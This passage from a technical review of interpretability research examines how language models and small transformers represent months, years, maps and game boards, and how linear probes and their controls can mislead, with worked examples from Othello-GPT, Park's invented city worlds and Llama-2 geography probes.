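In other networks too, a successful linear probe does not establish the shape of the layout. *The Shape of Beliefs* reports that linear probes could separate nine values of a mean, from 300 to 700, at every layer, even though the layout is curved. In Park's small transformers, linear probes could read x and y from layouts as different as thin threads and two-dimensional sheets. To test for flatness, a researcher has to check whether a probe can also predict other quantities, such as x² or membership of a single country. If it can, the layout contains more than a flat map.

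### Why months form a circle

Language models represent January near December without being explicitly trained to. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this arrangement to how often words appear near each other.

They start with static word embeddings, the kind of fixed vectors that Word2Vec produces. For every pair among the 25,000 commonest words in English Wikipedia, they counted how often the two words occur within 16 words of each other, giving more weight to closer pairs, and compared this with chance:

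Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability of the pair, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of the individual words. M is positive for words that occur together more often than chance predicts. Earlier work had shown that Word2Vec approximately finds the vectors whose dot products best match M. These vectors are built from the leading eigenvectors of M, which are vectors that M stretches without turning. Each coordinate of a word's vector is the word's entry in one eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue (the factor by which M stretches that eigenvector).

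Now suppose that for the twelve months M depends only on their separation, so that March and May have the same value as November and January. Call this value C(d) for months that are d apart. Number the months j = 1 to 12 and try the wave vⱼ = cos(30°j), which rises and falls once a year. Multiplying it by M gives, for month j,

Σ C(d) cos(30°(j + d)) = cos(30°j) Σ C(d) cos(30°d) − sin(30°j) Σ C(d) sin(30°d)

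where d runs over all twelve separations, forwards and backwards. The last sum is zero, because d months forwards and d months backwards have the same C but opposite sines. What remains is the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave sin(30°j) is another, with the same eigenvalue, and so the embedding uses both at equal strength. Month j sits at r(cos 30°j, sin 30°j), which puts the twelve months in order around a circle, 30° apart.

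Waves with two, three or more cycles a year are also eigenvectors, with eigenvalues that depend on C. If C(0) is 1 and C halves with each month of separation, the eigenvalues for one, two and three cycles a year are 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61. Once the average is subtracted, the first circle (one cycle a year) accounts for 44% of the months' variance and the second (two cycles) for 22%. January and July fall at the same point on the second circle. Plotting one of its axes as height above the first circle bends the ring into a saddle, which researchers call a "Pringle" after the crisp.

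A linear probe trained to predict the month number, 1 to 12, from the first circle alone would get an R² of 0.63, close to the 0.61 for a continuous circle. Adding the second circle would raise the R² to 0.79.

Real text roughly fits the assumption. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) tested it on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. Separation alone accounted for 87% of the variance in how the months co-occur. Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart in the first circle and 66° apart in the second, compared with 30° and 60° under perfect symmetry.

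Karkada and colleagues then removed the direct evidence of month order by setting every month-to-month entry of M to the value expected by chance, and the circle still formed in the right order. This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Ten such words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were useless for this. The eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, and changing the 144 entries among the months has little effect on them.

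The proofs cover only static embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues found the same shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. Context affects the shapes more in Gemma. "May" sits off the circle of months when it appears alone, since it is also a common verb, but the distortion fades through the layers if the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

Twelve months or seven weekdays give only a few points, so a ring drawn through them may imply more structure than the network contains. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined web text excerpts that each ended in a weekday. Activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring weekdays were only 0.90 of a radius apart. The study found that activations from natural text don't systematically occupy the regions between weekdays.

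### Years, maps and globes

Years don't wrap around, so Karkada and colleagues model them as points on a line from −1 to 1, where the co-occurrence of two years decays exponentially with the distance between them. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer come in matched sine and cosine pairs, and they don't complete a whole number of cycles. The first is a sine that rises along most of the timeline and can turn back slightly near the ends. The second is highest in the middle and low at both ends. Together they form an open arch, and faster waves add ripples to it.

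An open line is much easier for a linear probe to read than a circle, because its two ends are different points and the label has no jump. If co-occurrence falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over half the timeline, the first wave completes about two-thirds of a cycle, and a linear probe on that wave alone gets an R² of 0.95. If co-occurrence falls much faster, the first wave gets closer to a full cycle and the R² drops towards 0.61.

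In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars. The theory treats time evenly, but far more has been written about the wars than about other periods. Gemma adds another distortion because it splits years into digits, so years that end in the same digits, like 1735 and 1835, get similar activations.

On a map, the waves run in two directions. The 48 mainland American states don't form a regular grid, so Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically, from a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, and the leading components of the word embeddings and of Gemma's activations look similar. The researchers had to discard Gemma's first component, which mostly distinguished states with two-token names, such as West Virginia. On simulated square grids,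 the map was accurate at the centre but distorted at the edges.

These slow waves explain why a probe can read coordinates from a bent map. The slowest ones rise roughly steadily from one side to the other, and the probe can correct them with faster ones. For layouts that wrap around, Karkada and colleagues prove that the unexplained share of the variance falls at least as fast as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of components. Halving this bound takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a few components put places in roughly the right order, while accurate coordinates need many more.

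On a sphere the waves are spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues prove that if co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two points, the components come in blocks of three, five, seven and so on. The block of three gives the X, Y and Z coordinates of an ordinary sphere, and the later blocks bend that sphere into further dimensions. They found this pattern, rather than an ordinary sphere, in the night-sky activations of five of the seven models that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had probed. For points spread evenly over the sphere, adding the block of five raises the best linear R² for longitude from 0.56 to 0.69, and adding the block of seven as well raises it to 0.77.

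## Networks trained on a world whose map is known

Outsiders don't know exactly what Llama-2's training text says about Denver, so if a probe puts the city in the wrong place, the error could come from the text, the network or the probe. To avoid this problem, researchers invent a small world and train a small network on questions about it without giving it the coordinates. They know every true position and can change the task while keeping the world the same. Because the networks are tiny and their worlds are simple, the results show what training can produce but may not apply to large language models.

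### Seven tasks on one map

Park's flat world contains 5,075 cities, all with more than 100,000 people. Each city's x and y coordinates are ten times its longitude and latitude. Its name is a random number below 10,000, so unlike "Dallas County, Iowa", it contains no information about where the city is. A typical line of training text is dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769, which means the two cities are 76.9 degrees apart on the flat map. The network receives these lines one character at a time and learns to predict the next character, but never receives the coordinates.

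There are seven kinds of question. The third column of the table lists the changes to the map that leave every answer the same. The last column describes the layout that formed when Park trained a network on that kind of question alone.

| Task | Answer | Changes that leave the answers the same | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | Number | Shift, rotation, reflection | Threads |
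| Perimeter of a polygon | Number | Shift, rotation, reflection | Often a sheet |
| Angle formed by three cities | Degrees | The same, and a change of scale | Sheet |
| Area of a triangle | Number | Any shift, stretch or shear that preserves area | Arcs |
| Compass direction | One of eight | Shift, change of scale | Regional fragments |
| Is a city inside the outline of others? | True or false | Any shift, stretch, shear or rotation | Diffuse cloud |
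| Do two line segments cross? | True or false | Any shift, stretch, shear or rotation | Not learned |

The networks have six layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers. Park recorded the residual stream at layer 5 for the last digit of a city's number and for the punctuation mark after it, and joined the two vectors into one of 256 numbers. Park then used ordinary least squares to fit one probe for x and one for y on 3,250 cities, and tested them on 1,250 others. The probes had little need for a ridge penalty because each had more than twelve training cities per weight.

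Park left out the cities whose numbers begin with zero because they formed separate clusters, which came from the notation and not from geography. The numerical answers never begin with a zero, so a leading zero may indicate that the digits are a name.

R² came close to 1 for every task except line crossing. The crossing network never learned its task, and its R² never rose. It is a useful control because it received the same kind of names and Park probed it in the same way, so the other networks' high scores must come from what they learned.

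A linear probe can undo every change in the third column, so these scores don't show that a network represents the map in Park's own coordinates. For example, a network trained on triangle areas could represent a badly sheared map and still get a perfect score.

### A flat world is flat in its answers too

Park dropped spherical coordinates partly to make linear probing easy, but also argues that the world's geometry can be built into the task's definition. A network receives only answers, so the geometry depends on whether the distance formula uses straight lines on a map or great circles on a globe, regardless of which coordinates the researcher uses to store locations.

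The formulas in this experiment treat the world as a flat map. Auckland and Honolulu are about 64 degrees apart on a globe, but the correct answer in Park's world is about 338 degrees, because the two cities are near opposite edges of the map. A flat layout suits these questions, so the high scores for x and y are not evidence of how a network would arrange a round world.

### Same coordinates, different layouts

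The layouts in the table come from plotting the leading principal components. They varied between training runs, but each task's general type of layout was recognisable across three random starting points. The arrangement of cities became essentially fixed in the first 15% or so of training, but accuracy kept improving long afterwards.

To compare networks without choosing a target, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, take the dot product between the activations of every pair of cities, after subtracting the average activation. This gives a square table K for one network and L for the other, and

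CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two layouts are the same apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale. Between networks trained on different single tasks, CKA fell as low as 0.48, even leaving out the crossing network.

Linear probes can reach an R² near 1 on two networks even when the CKA between them is 0.48. If there is little noise, least squares recovers a coordinate even when it accounts for little of the variance in the activations, whereas CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. Both networks therefore represent the coordinates, but the coordinates may account for very different shares of each network's variance.

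Training on two tasks together made the networks' layouts much more similar. Every pair of two-task networks had a CKA above 0.84, including pairs with no task in common. Networks could also learn the crossing task alongside any other task, though none had learned it alone, perhaps because training on the other task gave them a map to use. In a network trained on all seven tasks, a plot of the principal components looked like a world map, although Park had used no coordinates to make the plot.

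Park treats this as partial evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on many tasks should converge because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one. All the networks had the same design, so the experiment doesn't test whether networks with different designs also converge. Nor does it explain why distance, which seems the most map-like of the tasks, produces threads.

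### Atlantis

Park then added 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean, centred on 35° north and 35° west. The seven-task network had not been trained on them. Park fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 100,000 questions of one kind, each involving at least one Atlantis city, mixed with some of the original data to preserve what it had learned about the rest of the world.

Because all the tasks depend on the same positions, a network with a single shared map should be able to learn Atlantis's location from one task and use it in the other six. Fine-tuning on angles came close to this and improved the answers about Atlantis on every task, while fine-tuning on distances improved only the distance answers. When Park fine-tuned on pairs of tasks, pairs that included distance often gave worse results than the better task of the pair alone.

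The probes showed a similar split. Park fitted a linear probe to 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. The probe placed the new cities roughly correctly after the network was fine-tuned on angle and compass questions, but failed completely after fine-tuning on distance and perimeter questions. Across all the pairs, the errors were nearly ten times larger when distance was involved. In a network that had Atlantis in its training data from the start, the probe located the new cities as well as any others, so their mid-ocean position didn't cause the failures.

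The network fine-tuned on distances could answer distance questions about Atlantis, so it had learned something about where Atlantis is. Park hypothesizes that this information went into directions that the shared map doesn't use and that the old probe therefore doesn't read. The evidence is correlational, but it shows that a probe can work on a random sample of held-out cities and fail on cities that the network learned later. In that case, a bad prediction is only weak evidence that the network hasn't learned the location.

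### A walker whose position is divided by time

Park chose tasks computed directly from x and y, so it is not very surprising that x and y can be read from the networks. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), the readable quantities differ from the ones most people would write down.

The world is a square grid. A walker starts at the origin, moves left, right, up or down at random, and must reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 steps. In the simplest version the endpoint is the origin, a second version has two possible endpoints, and a third has obstacles. The network receives the moves so far, up to seven, and predicts the next one. The best possible prediction depends only on the walker's position (x, y) and the number of steps taken, t. The 36 small transformers in the study predicted about as well as is theoretically possible.

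The cleanest description of the activations after the first attention step is x/t, y/t and the logarithm of t, rather than x, y and t. Attention in a transformer combines information from earlier tokens using a weighted average, and in these networks the weights are nearly equal. Each "right" adds a certain vector, each "left" adds roughly the opposite one, and "up" and "down" do the same along another direction. Averaging over t moves therefore gives the total displacement divided by t. For example, after right, right, up, right, the walker is at (3, 1), and the activation represents (0.75, 0.25).

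Each position in the sequence also adds its own vector, regardless of the move. The average of these vectors depends only on t, and log t approximates it well.

A linear probe recovered the three quantities from held-out positions with an R² between 0.84 and 0.99 across the 36 transformers. The study also fitted the reverse regression, predicting the whole activation from the three quantities, which gave an R² of 0.86 to 0.99 in the networks examined most closely. The three quantities therefore account for nearly all the variation in those networks' activations. An ordinary probe can't establish this, because it tests only whether a quantity can be read from the activation. Researchers can run the same check whenever they think they have found a network's own coordinates.

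Suppose a researcher had probed for plain x. Since x is t times x/t, it is a product of two things the activation holds, and a linear probe can't multiply them. The best it can do is to multiply x/t by one compromise value for every step. For a walker that returns to the origin after 20 steps, the variance of x at step t is t(20 − t)/38. Giving the first seven steps equal weight, the best multiplier is

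Σ(20 − t) / Σ((20 − t)/t) = 112/44.9 ≈ 2.5

and the resulting R² is 112²/(44.9 × 420) ≈ 0.67, where 420 is the sum of t(20 − t). A walker three squares to the right of the origin would come out at 2.5 after three steps but at 1.25 after six. A small neural network used as a probe could learn the multiplication and do much better, and the researcher might then report that the model stores position nonlinearly. In fact it stores an average, and that average is linearly readable.

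The layout depends on the type of network as well as on the task. The study also trained 60 recurrent networks, which read one move at a time and carry a summary forward. They predicted about as well as the transformers, and linear probes could recover the same three quantities, but those quantities explained only 48% to 79% of the variance in the top layer. In the transformers, the coordinates stayed clean only until the next stage of the layer, which bent them towards the prediction of the next move. In one obstacle network, the R² for the three quantities fell from 0.84 to 0.08.

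A network may also group places by the actions possible there. The Manhattan network in *World Modeling in Transformers* was trained on random taxi routes written as turns, and it has a direction for each of 4,516 intersections. For 91% of them, the direction is closer to the average for intersections with the same legal moves than to the average for any other group. Nearness on the map has a weaker effect. A probe can still read latitude and longitude almost perfectly, but someone who looked only at that score would miss the grouping by legal moves, which is the strongest pattern in the layout.

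### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known case of a mistaken target comes from Othello, a game played on an 8-by-8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Placing a disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs, so a single move can change squares far from where the disc was placed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves such as "D3, E3", with no rules and no board, and learned to predict legal next moves. Its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They also trained a version on data that left out all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorised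 games can't explain the result.

They then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7%, compared with around 25% on an untrained network, so they were evidently reading something the network had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

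To test whether the network used this board, they adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output showed one chosen disc flipped, then let the network continue. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

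A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels. With the black and white labels, the best linear probe reached about 75% and the best nonlinear probe 98.7%.

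The labels matter because a linear probe can succeed at reading whether a disc is mine or yours and still fail to read its colour. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour, with +1 for black, is then p × m. If the activation contains m along one direction, m equals the colour on black's turns and minus the colour on white's turns. Over a whole game the two cancel, so the correlation between m and the colour is about zero. Adding p to the activation doesn't help a linear probe, because it can't multiply p by m, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

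The linear black-and-white probe still reached 75% because part of the task is easy. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether someone has played there, and Nanda and colleagues read this with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step. The original colour of a disc is also easy to guess from who placed it. Garg built a predictor that uses who placed each disc but does not account for flips, which reached 80%, more than the linear probe. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, the same kind of predictor reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, so this probe must be reading the effect of flips.

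The new labels also made it much easier to change the board. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream at each layer, with no gradient descent. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which cut errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

Li and colleagues' intervention is still good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board. But it couldn't show what form that representation takes, because gradient descent through a nonlinear probe can move an activation along a linear direction without revealing that it has done so. Their probe results also correctly showed that colour is a nonlinear function of these activations. The mistake was to infer from this that the network's representation of the board must be nonlinear.

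Later work supports the view that Othello networks represent the board linearly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) recovered the board with linear probes from a separately trained network, even when it had only one layer. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), removing each square's probe directions from layer 5 reduced linear probe accuracy from 99.4% to 33%, even after a new probe was trained. This is chance for three labels, so layer 5 contained no second linear copy of the board.

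An Othello probe classifies each of the 64 squares separately, so it doesn't directly show whether the network represents the squares as neighbours on a grid. When Li and colleagues plotted the probe weights for all the squares, neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, a hint that the network does represent the grid. But probes on an untrained network gave a jumbled version of the same grid, so part of the pattern comes from the moves themselves.

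### Choosing what to predict

Probing Othello-GPT and the grid walkers gives misleading results for the same reason. In both cases, a linear probe can read a quantity from the network, but the researcher's label is that quantity multiplied by a factor that changes from step to step. The factor is t for the walkers and alternates between +1 and −1 in Othello. Pooling all the steps therefore makes the relation between the network's activations and the label look nonlinear.

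If a nonlinear probe does far better than a linear one, researchers can check whether the label is the cause by fitting separate linear probes at each step, or for each value of any other variable that might be interfering. With only black's turns in the data, for example, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so the linear probe for colour should succeed. If the separate probes all do well but need different weights, the label is probably the cause.

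A researcher who tries enough labels will eventually find one that fits, and a complicated label can contain computation that is wrongly credited to the network. The "mine" and "yours" labels are convincing for two reasons besides the probe score. They follow from the rules, since swapping every disc's colour turns black's legal moves into white's, and adding the corresponding directions to the network's activations changes its moves as expected.

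It is sometimes unclear which quantity to call natural. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. The neuron could be described as representing distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly. The second description fits the calculation better because Newton's formula divides by the squared distance.

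A poor linear score can also mean that the network has learned a poor map. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examined a transformer trained on planetary orbits, in which the best linear directions for x and y only roughly matched the true positions. Changing the training settings was enough to produce a good linear map, which suggests that the original network had learned a poor map rather than stored a good one nonlinearly.

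## Checking that the map is in the model and not in the probe

A coordinate probe gets geographic information from both the network's activations and the true coordinates that the researcher uses to fit it. If the activations encode only which places belong to the same country, the probe can still produce a good map, because the regression supplies each country's position. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem about their own results. They expected Llama-2 to have a nearly separate direction for membership of each country, and those directions would be enough to build a latitude probe.

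### A map made from three countries

Suppose a network knows which country a place is in and nothing else about its location. It has perpendicular directions for France, Kenya and Japan. The activation for a French place has f = 1 along the first direction and zeros along the others, and k and j do the same job for Kenya and Japan. The average French place is at about 47° north and 2° east, the average Kenyan place is on the equator at 38° east, and the average Japanese place is at 36° north and 138° east. Least squares then gives

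latitude = 47f + 0k + 36j

longitude = 2f + 38k + 138j

This probe puts Sapporo at 36° north and 138° east. It puts Fukuoka, about 1,400 km from Sapporo, at the same point. With 200 countries instead of three, its predictions would look like a world map with the continents in the right places.

That arrangement comes from the labels, not from the network. The three countries are equally far apart in the network's activations, but on Earth France is about 6,300 km from Kenya and 9,800 km from Japan. If the researcher swapped the labels of France and Japan before fitting, the probe would reproduce the countries' average positions just as well.

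Barenholtz's country-average predictor had an R² of 0.96 for latitude, higher than any Llama-2 probe score, so the main probe scores can't rule out the possibility that the probes rely on country membership. Feuerstein and colleagues built their city vectors from text that named the country, such as "Manhattan, United States", so their geographic axes may partly reflect the country's name.

Country membership can't fully explain the probe results for Llama-2. All the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's American dataset are in one country, yet the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on it. But the probes could be using state membership in the same way, so the concern applies to groups of any size.

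### Random labels

A probe with enough weights can learn a task by itself, using the activations only to tell one item from another. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained new probes to predict those tags. Because the random tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

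Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe's tiny advantage on the real task may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but 5.4 points lower selectivity, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

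Liétard and colleagues adapted the idea to coordinates by shuffling the positions of their cities at random and refitting the probe, ten times over. They reported the probe error reduction,

1 − (error with true coordinates) / (error with shuffled coordinates)

which is 0 if the probe does no better than it does on shuffled data, and 1 if it is perfect. With linear probes it was 0.56 for BERT-Large, 0.50 for Word2Vec and 0.36 for GPT-2.

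Shuffling is a much weaker test for cities than for words. Most words in a test sentence also appear in the training sentences, so a probe can do well on the control task by memorising their random tags. Each city is in either the training set or the test set, so memorising shuffled positions for the training cities doesn't help with the test cities, and the control probe is bound to do badly. Beating it shows that the real probe's score isn't due to chance, but a probe on a network that stores only country membership would also beat it easily, because shuffling scatters each country's cities across the globe.

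*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises even the original version of the control task. It argues that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task trivial and unlike real language. In English, for example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag every time.

To test whether country membership explains the probe's score, a control could move each country to a random position while keeping its places together. If the probe scored nearly as well on this scrambled world as on the real one, country membership would be enough to explain its score. The score would then be no evidence for a map, although the network could still hold both a map and country labels.

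### Untrained networks and bare spelling

The location information may also have been in the input already, with the network only passing it on. In *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) drew a recognisable world map from an untrained network. They took places from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset in the top ten countries in FIFA's football rankings, passed data about each place through one layer of random weights, and fitted a ridge probe to the output.

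However, the data they passed in included each place's country and coordinates. They had halved each coordinate and added noise of at most about 2.5 degrees, which barely disguises positions that differ by tens of degrees. They justified including the coordinates by arguing that Llama-2's training text very probably contains them, or things that correlate closely with them. That may well be true, but a trained model has to connect the coordinates in its training text with a bare name, and the random layer didn't have to. The experiment shows that random layers preserve information, but not that an untrained language model could place a city from its name.

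*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a fairer test. Its title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon's brain. The test used names from the same world dataset and 100 versions of Pythia-160m. Each version kept the model's learned token embeddings, the vectors that go into the first layer, but had random weights in every layer after them. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer.

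The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. That rules out chance, but the difference can still be small, because the random networks all score about the same and even a modest gain in R² amounts to many standard deviations.

This test kept the embeddings the model had learned from text, so the 0.45 measures what the model has learned about the separate pieces of a name before it combines them. Randomising the embeddings as well would show how much information about location the names alone contain.

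Garg's spelling-only predictor measures this without any network. It reached an R² of 0.61 on world places and 0.46 on American places. Garg treats this score as a floor and asks how much of the remaining distance to 1 the probe covers:

(probe R² − floor) / (1 − floor)

On world places, Llama-2-7b closes (0.88 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.70, of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect score, and the 70b model closes 0.77. On American places the figures are 0.63 and 0.75. Llama-2 therefore contributes a lot that the spelling predictors Garg tried do not. The correction matters more for some of the dates. On news headlines, spelling alone scored 0.45 and the 7b model scored 0.56, closing only about a fifth of the gap.

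A probe would also beat the spelling baseline if the network encoded only the country of each place, including places whose names don't reveal it. Comparisons with spelling and random weights therefore can't show whether the network encodes a map or only country membership.

### Leaving out a whole country

Block holdout addresses the problem more directly. If the researcher fits the probe only on French and Kenyan places in the three-country example, j is zero for every training place, so the regression gives it no weight. With an intercept and a very small ridge penalty, the probe puts every Japanese place at the midpoint of the other two countries' averages, at 23.5° north and 20° east, in the Libyan desert. If the network had a flat map, the probe could learn the directions for north and east from France and Kenya and extend them to Japan.

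Gurnee and Tegmark refitted their probes many times, leaving out a different country, state or period each time. They scored them by proximity error, which is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for chance. These are the averages for Llama-2-70b:

| Block | Error when included | Error when withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| American state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
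| Century, historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade, songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year, news headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for countries more than doubles but stays far below chance. The error for boroughs gets close to chance, which fits Garg's suspicion that the New York probes were reading borough names and numbers. The error for dates barely rises, but most withheld centuries have training data on both sides, so the probe only has to interpolate.

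Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the withheld countries and found that the probe had usually put them in the right direction from the centre of the training data, but not in the right place. They took this as weak evidence that the probe was reading something the model had learned, but had memorised the conversion from the model's coordinates to degrees.

They also pointed out that a model without a map could get the same result. Suppose the network has a direction for East Asia as well as one for Japan. A probe fitted without Japan can still learn where East Asia is from places in China and South Korea, and it will put Japanese places nearby. Its predictions will be much better than chance, even if the network doesn't represent how the countries of East Asia are arranged.

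However, a set of memberships starts to become a map when it has enough overlapping groups of different sizes. Gurnee and Tegmark guess that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest ones. If so, we should ask how fine the mesh is rather than whether Llama-2 has a map or just a list of memberships.

They also left whole types of place out of the probe's training data, to check whether the network had different latitude directions for, say, cities and natural landmarks. For Llama-2-70b, the error on world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the probe's directions mostly carry over from one type to another.

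Barenholtz made the test harder by withholding whole continents. Every representation in the study then did worse than always guessing the average of the withheld coordinates. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.89 for both coordinates to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas withheld, the median error in longitude was 152 degrees.

This is strong evidence against a flat map that a probe can extend from four continents to the fifth, but weaker evidence against other kinds of map. On a perfect globe, longitude isn't a linear function of position, so a probe fitted without the Americas would make huge errors there too. Predicting the three Cartesian coordinates would be a fairer test. Curvature explains the latitude errors less well. Latitude is almost linear on a plain globe, yet the median latitude error was 34 degrees when Europe was withheld. A more crumpled map could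 still explain this, because the ripples a probe relies on may not continue in the same way on an unseen continent.

Park's small transformer passed a block holdout on the invented cities of Atlantis when its training data included them from the start. But Atlantis lies between continents used to fit the probe, and Park's world is flat by design.

### Fixed word vectors

Barenholtz's main comparison is with static word embeddings from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, which have 300 numbers per word. Barenholtz represented each place by the average of the vectors for the words in its name, so no network processed the name. Barenholtz then fitted the same kind of ridge probe, using Gurnee and Tegmark's split of places into training and test sets. R² was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText.

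The word vectors give some idea of what such a probe can use. Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place's name rises or falls with longitude. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". Names from the far south were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". Some of the correlations were as high as 0.45, although none of these words is a coordinate.

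Averaging can't distinguish places with the same name. The Wikipedia article vectors that Barenholtz compared with Pythia avoid this problem. They come from Wikipedia2Vec, which trains each article's vector to predict the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with. Their R² was 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with Llama-2-7B's 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude on the same places. For the death years of historical figures, the two were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.82.

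The article vectors have an unfair advantage over Llama-2. Each vector is already matched to a specific place, whereas Llama-2 has to infer the place from its name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as does the place data. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed associations can support most of the decoding, and doesn't claim they are a fair comparison with a language model.

Most of Llama-2's remaining advantage comes from getting the country right. To measure order within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates, then correlated the remainders. A probe that used only the country would score zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Squaring Llama-2's correlations gives about 12% and 5% of the variation within countries. When Barenholtz replaced each of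 Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the differences the probe predicted between places in the same country had increased its squared error.

Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy can't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. This is right, but the two may not be mutually exclusive, since Karkada and colleagues showed that word co-occurrence can give static vectors a map. If a probe decodes coordinates as accurately from static vectors as from a language model, the model's layers may have added little to the map, but that wouldn't mean the model has no map.

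### What Llama-2 adds

Some results do favour the language model. Llama-2-7B's median error was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. But 758 km is more than the length of Portugal, so this is better evidence of a good map of the world than of good maps of individual countries.

Llama-2's activations also contain more information about where places lie within their countries than the correlations of 0.35 and 0.23 suggest. Barenholtz removed everything linearly predictable from a place's country from the activations, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. R² fell to 0.01 or less. Such a low value was almost inevitable, because only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. Even a within-country correlation of 0.55 adds only 0.04 × 0.55², or about 0.01, to R².

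The correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, well above those of the original probe. This is probably because fitting the original probe mainly favored weights that placed the countries correctly, which reduces squared error the most, and those weights disturbed the order within each country. When Barenholtz also removed the part of the remainder that GloVe vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Much of the order within countries therefore can't be recovered linearly from averaged word vectors.

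Tests on withheld periods of history give weak evidence for the same conclusion. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods by year of death and withheld one period at a time. Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia-2.8B had 0.11, while all the static vectors tested had negative scores.

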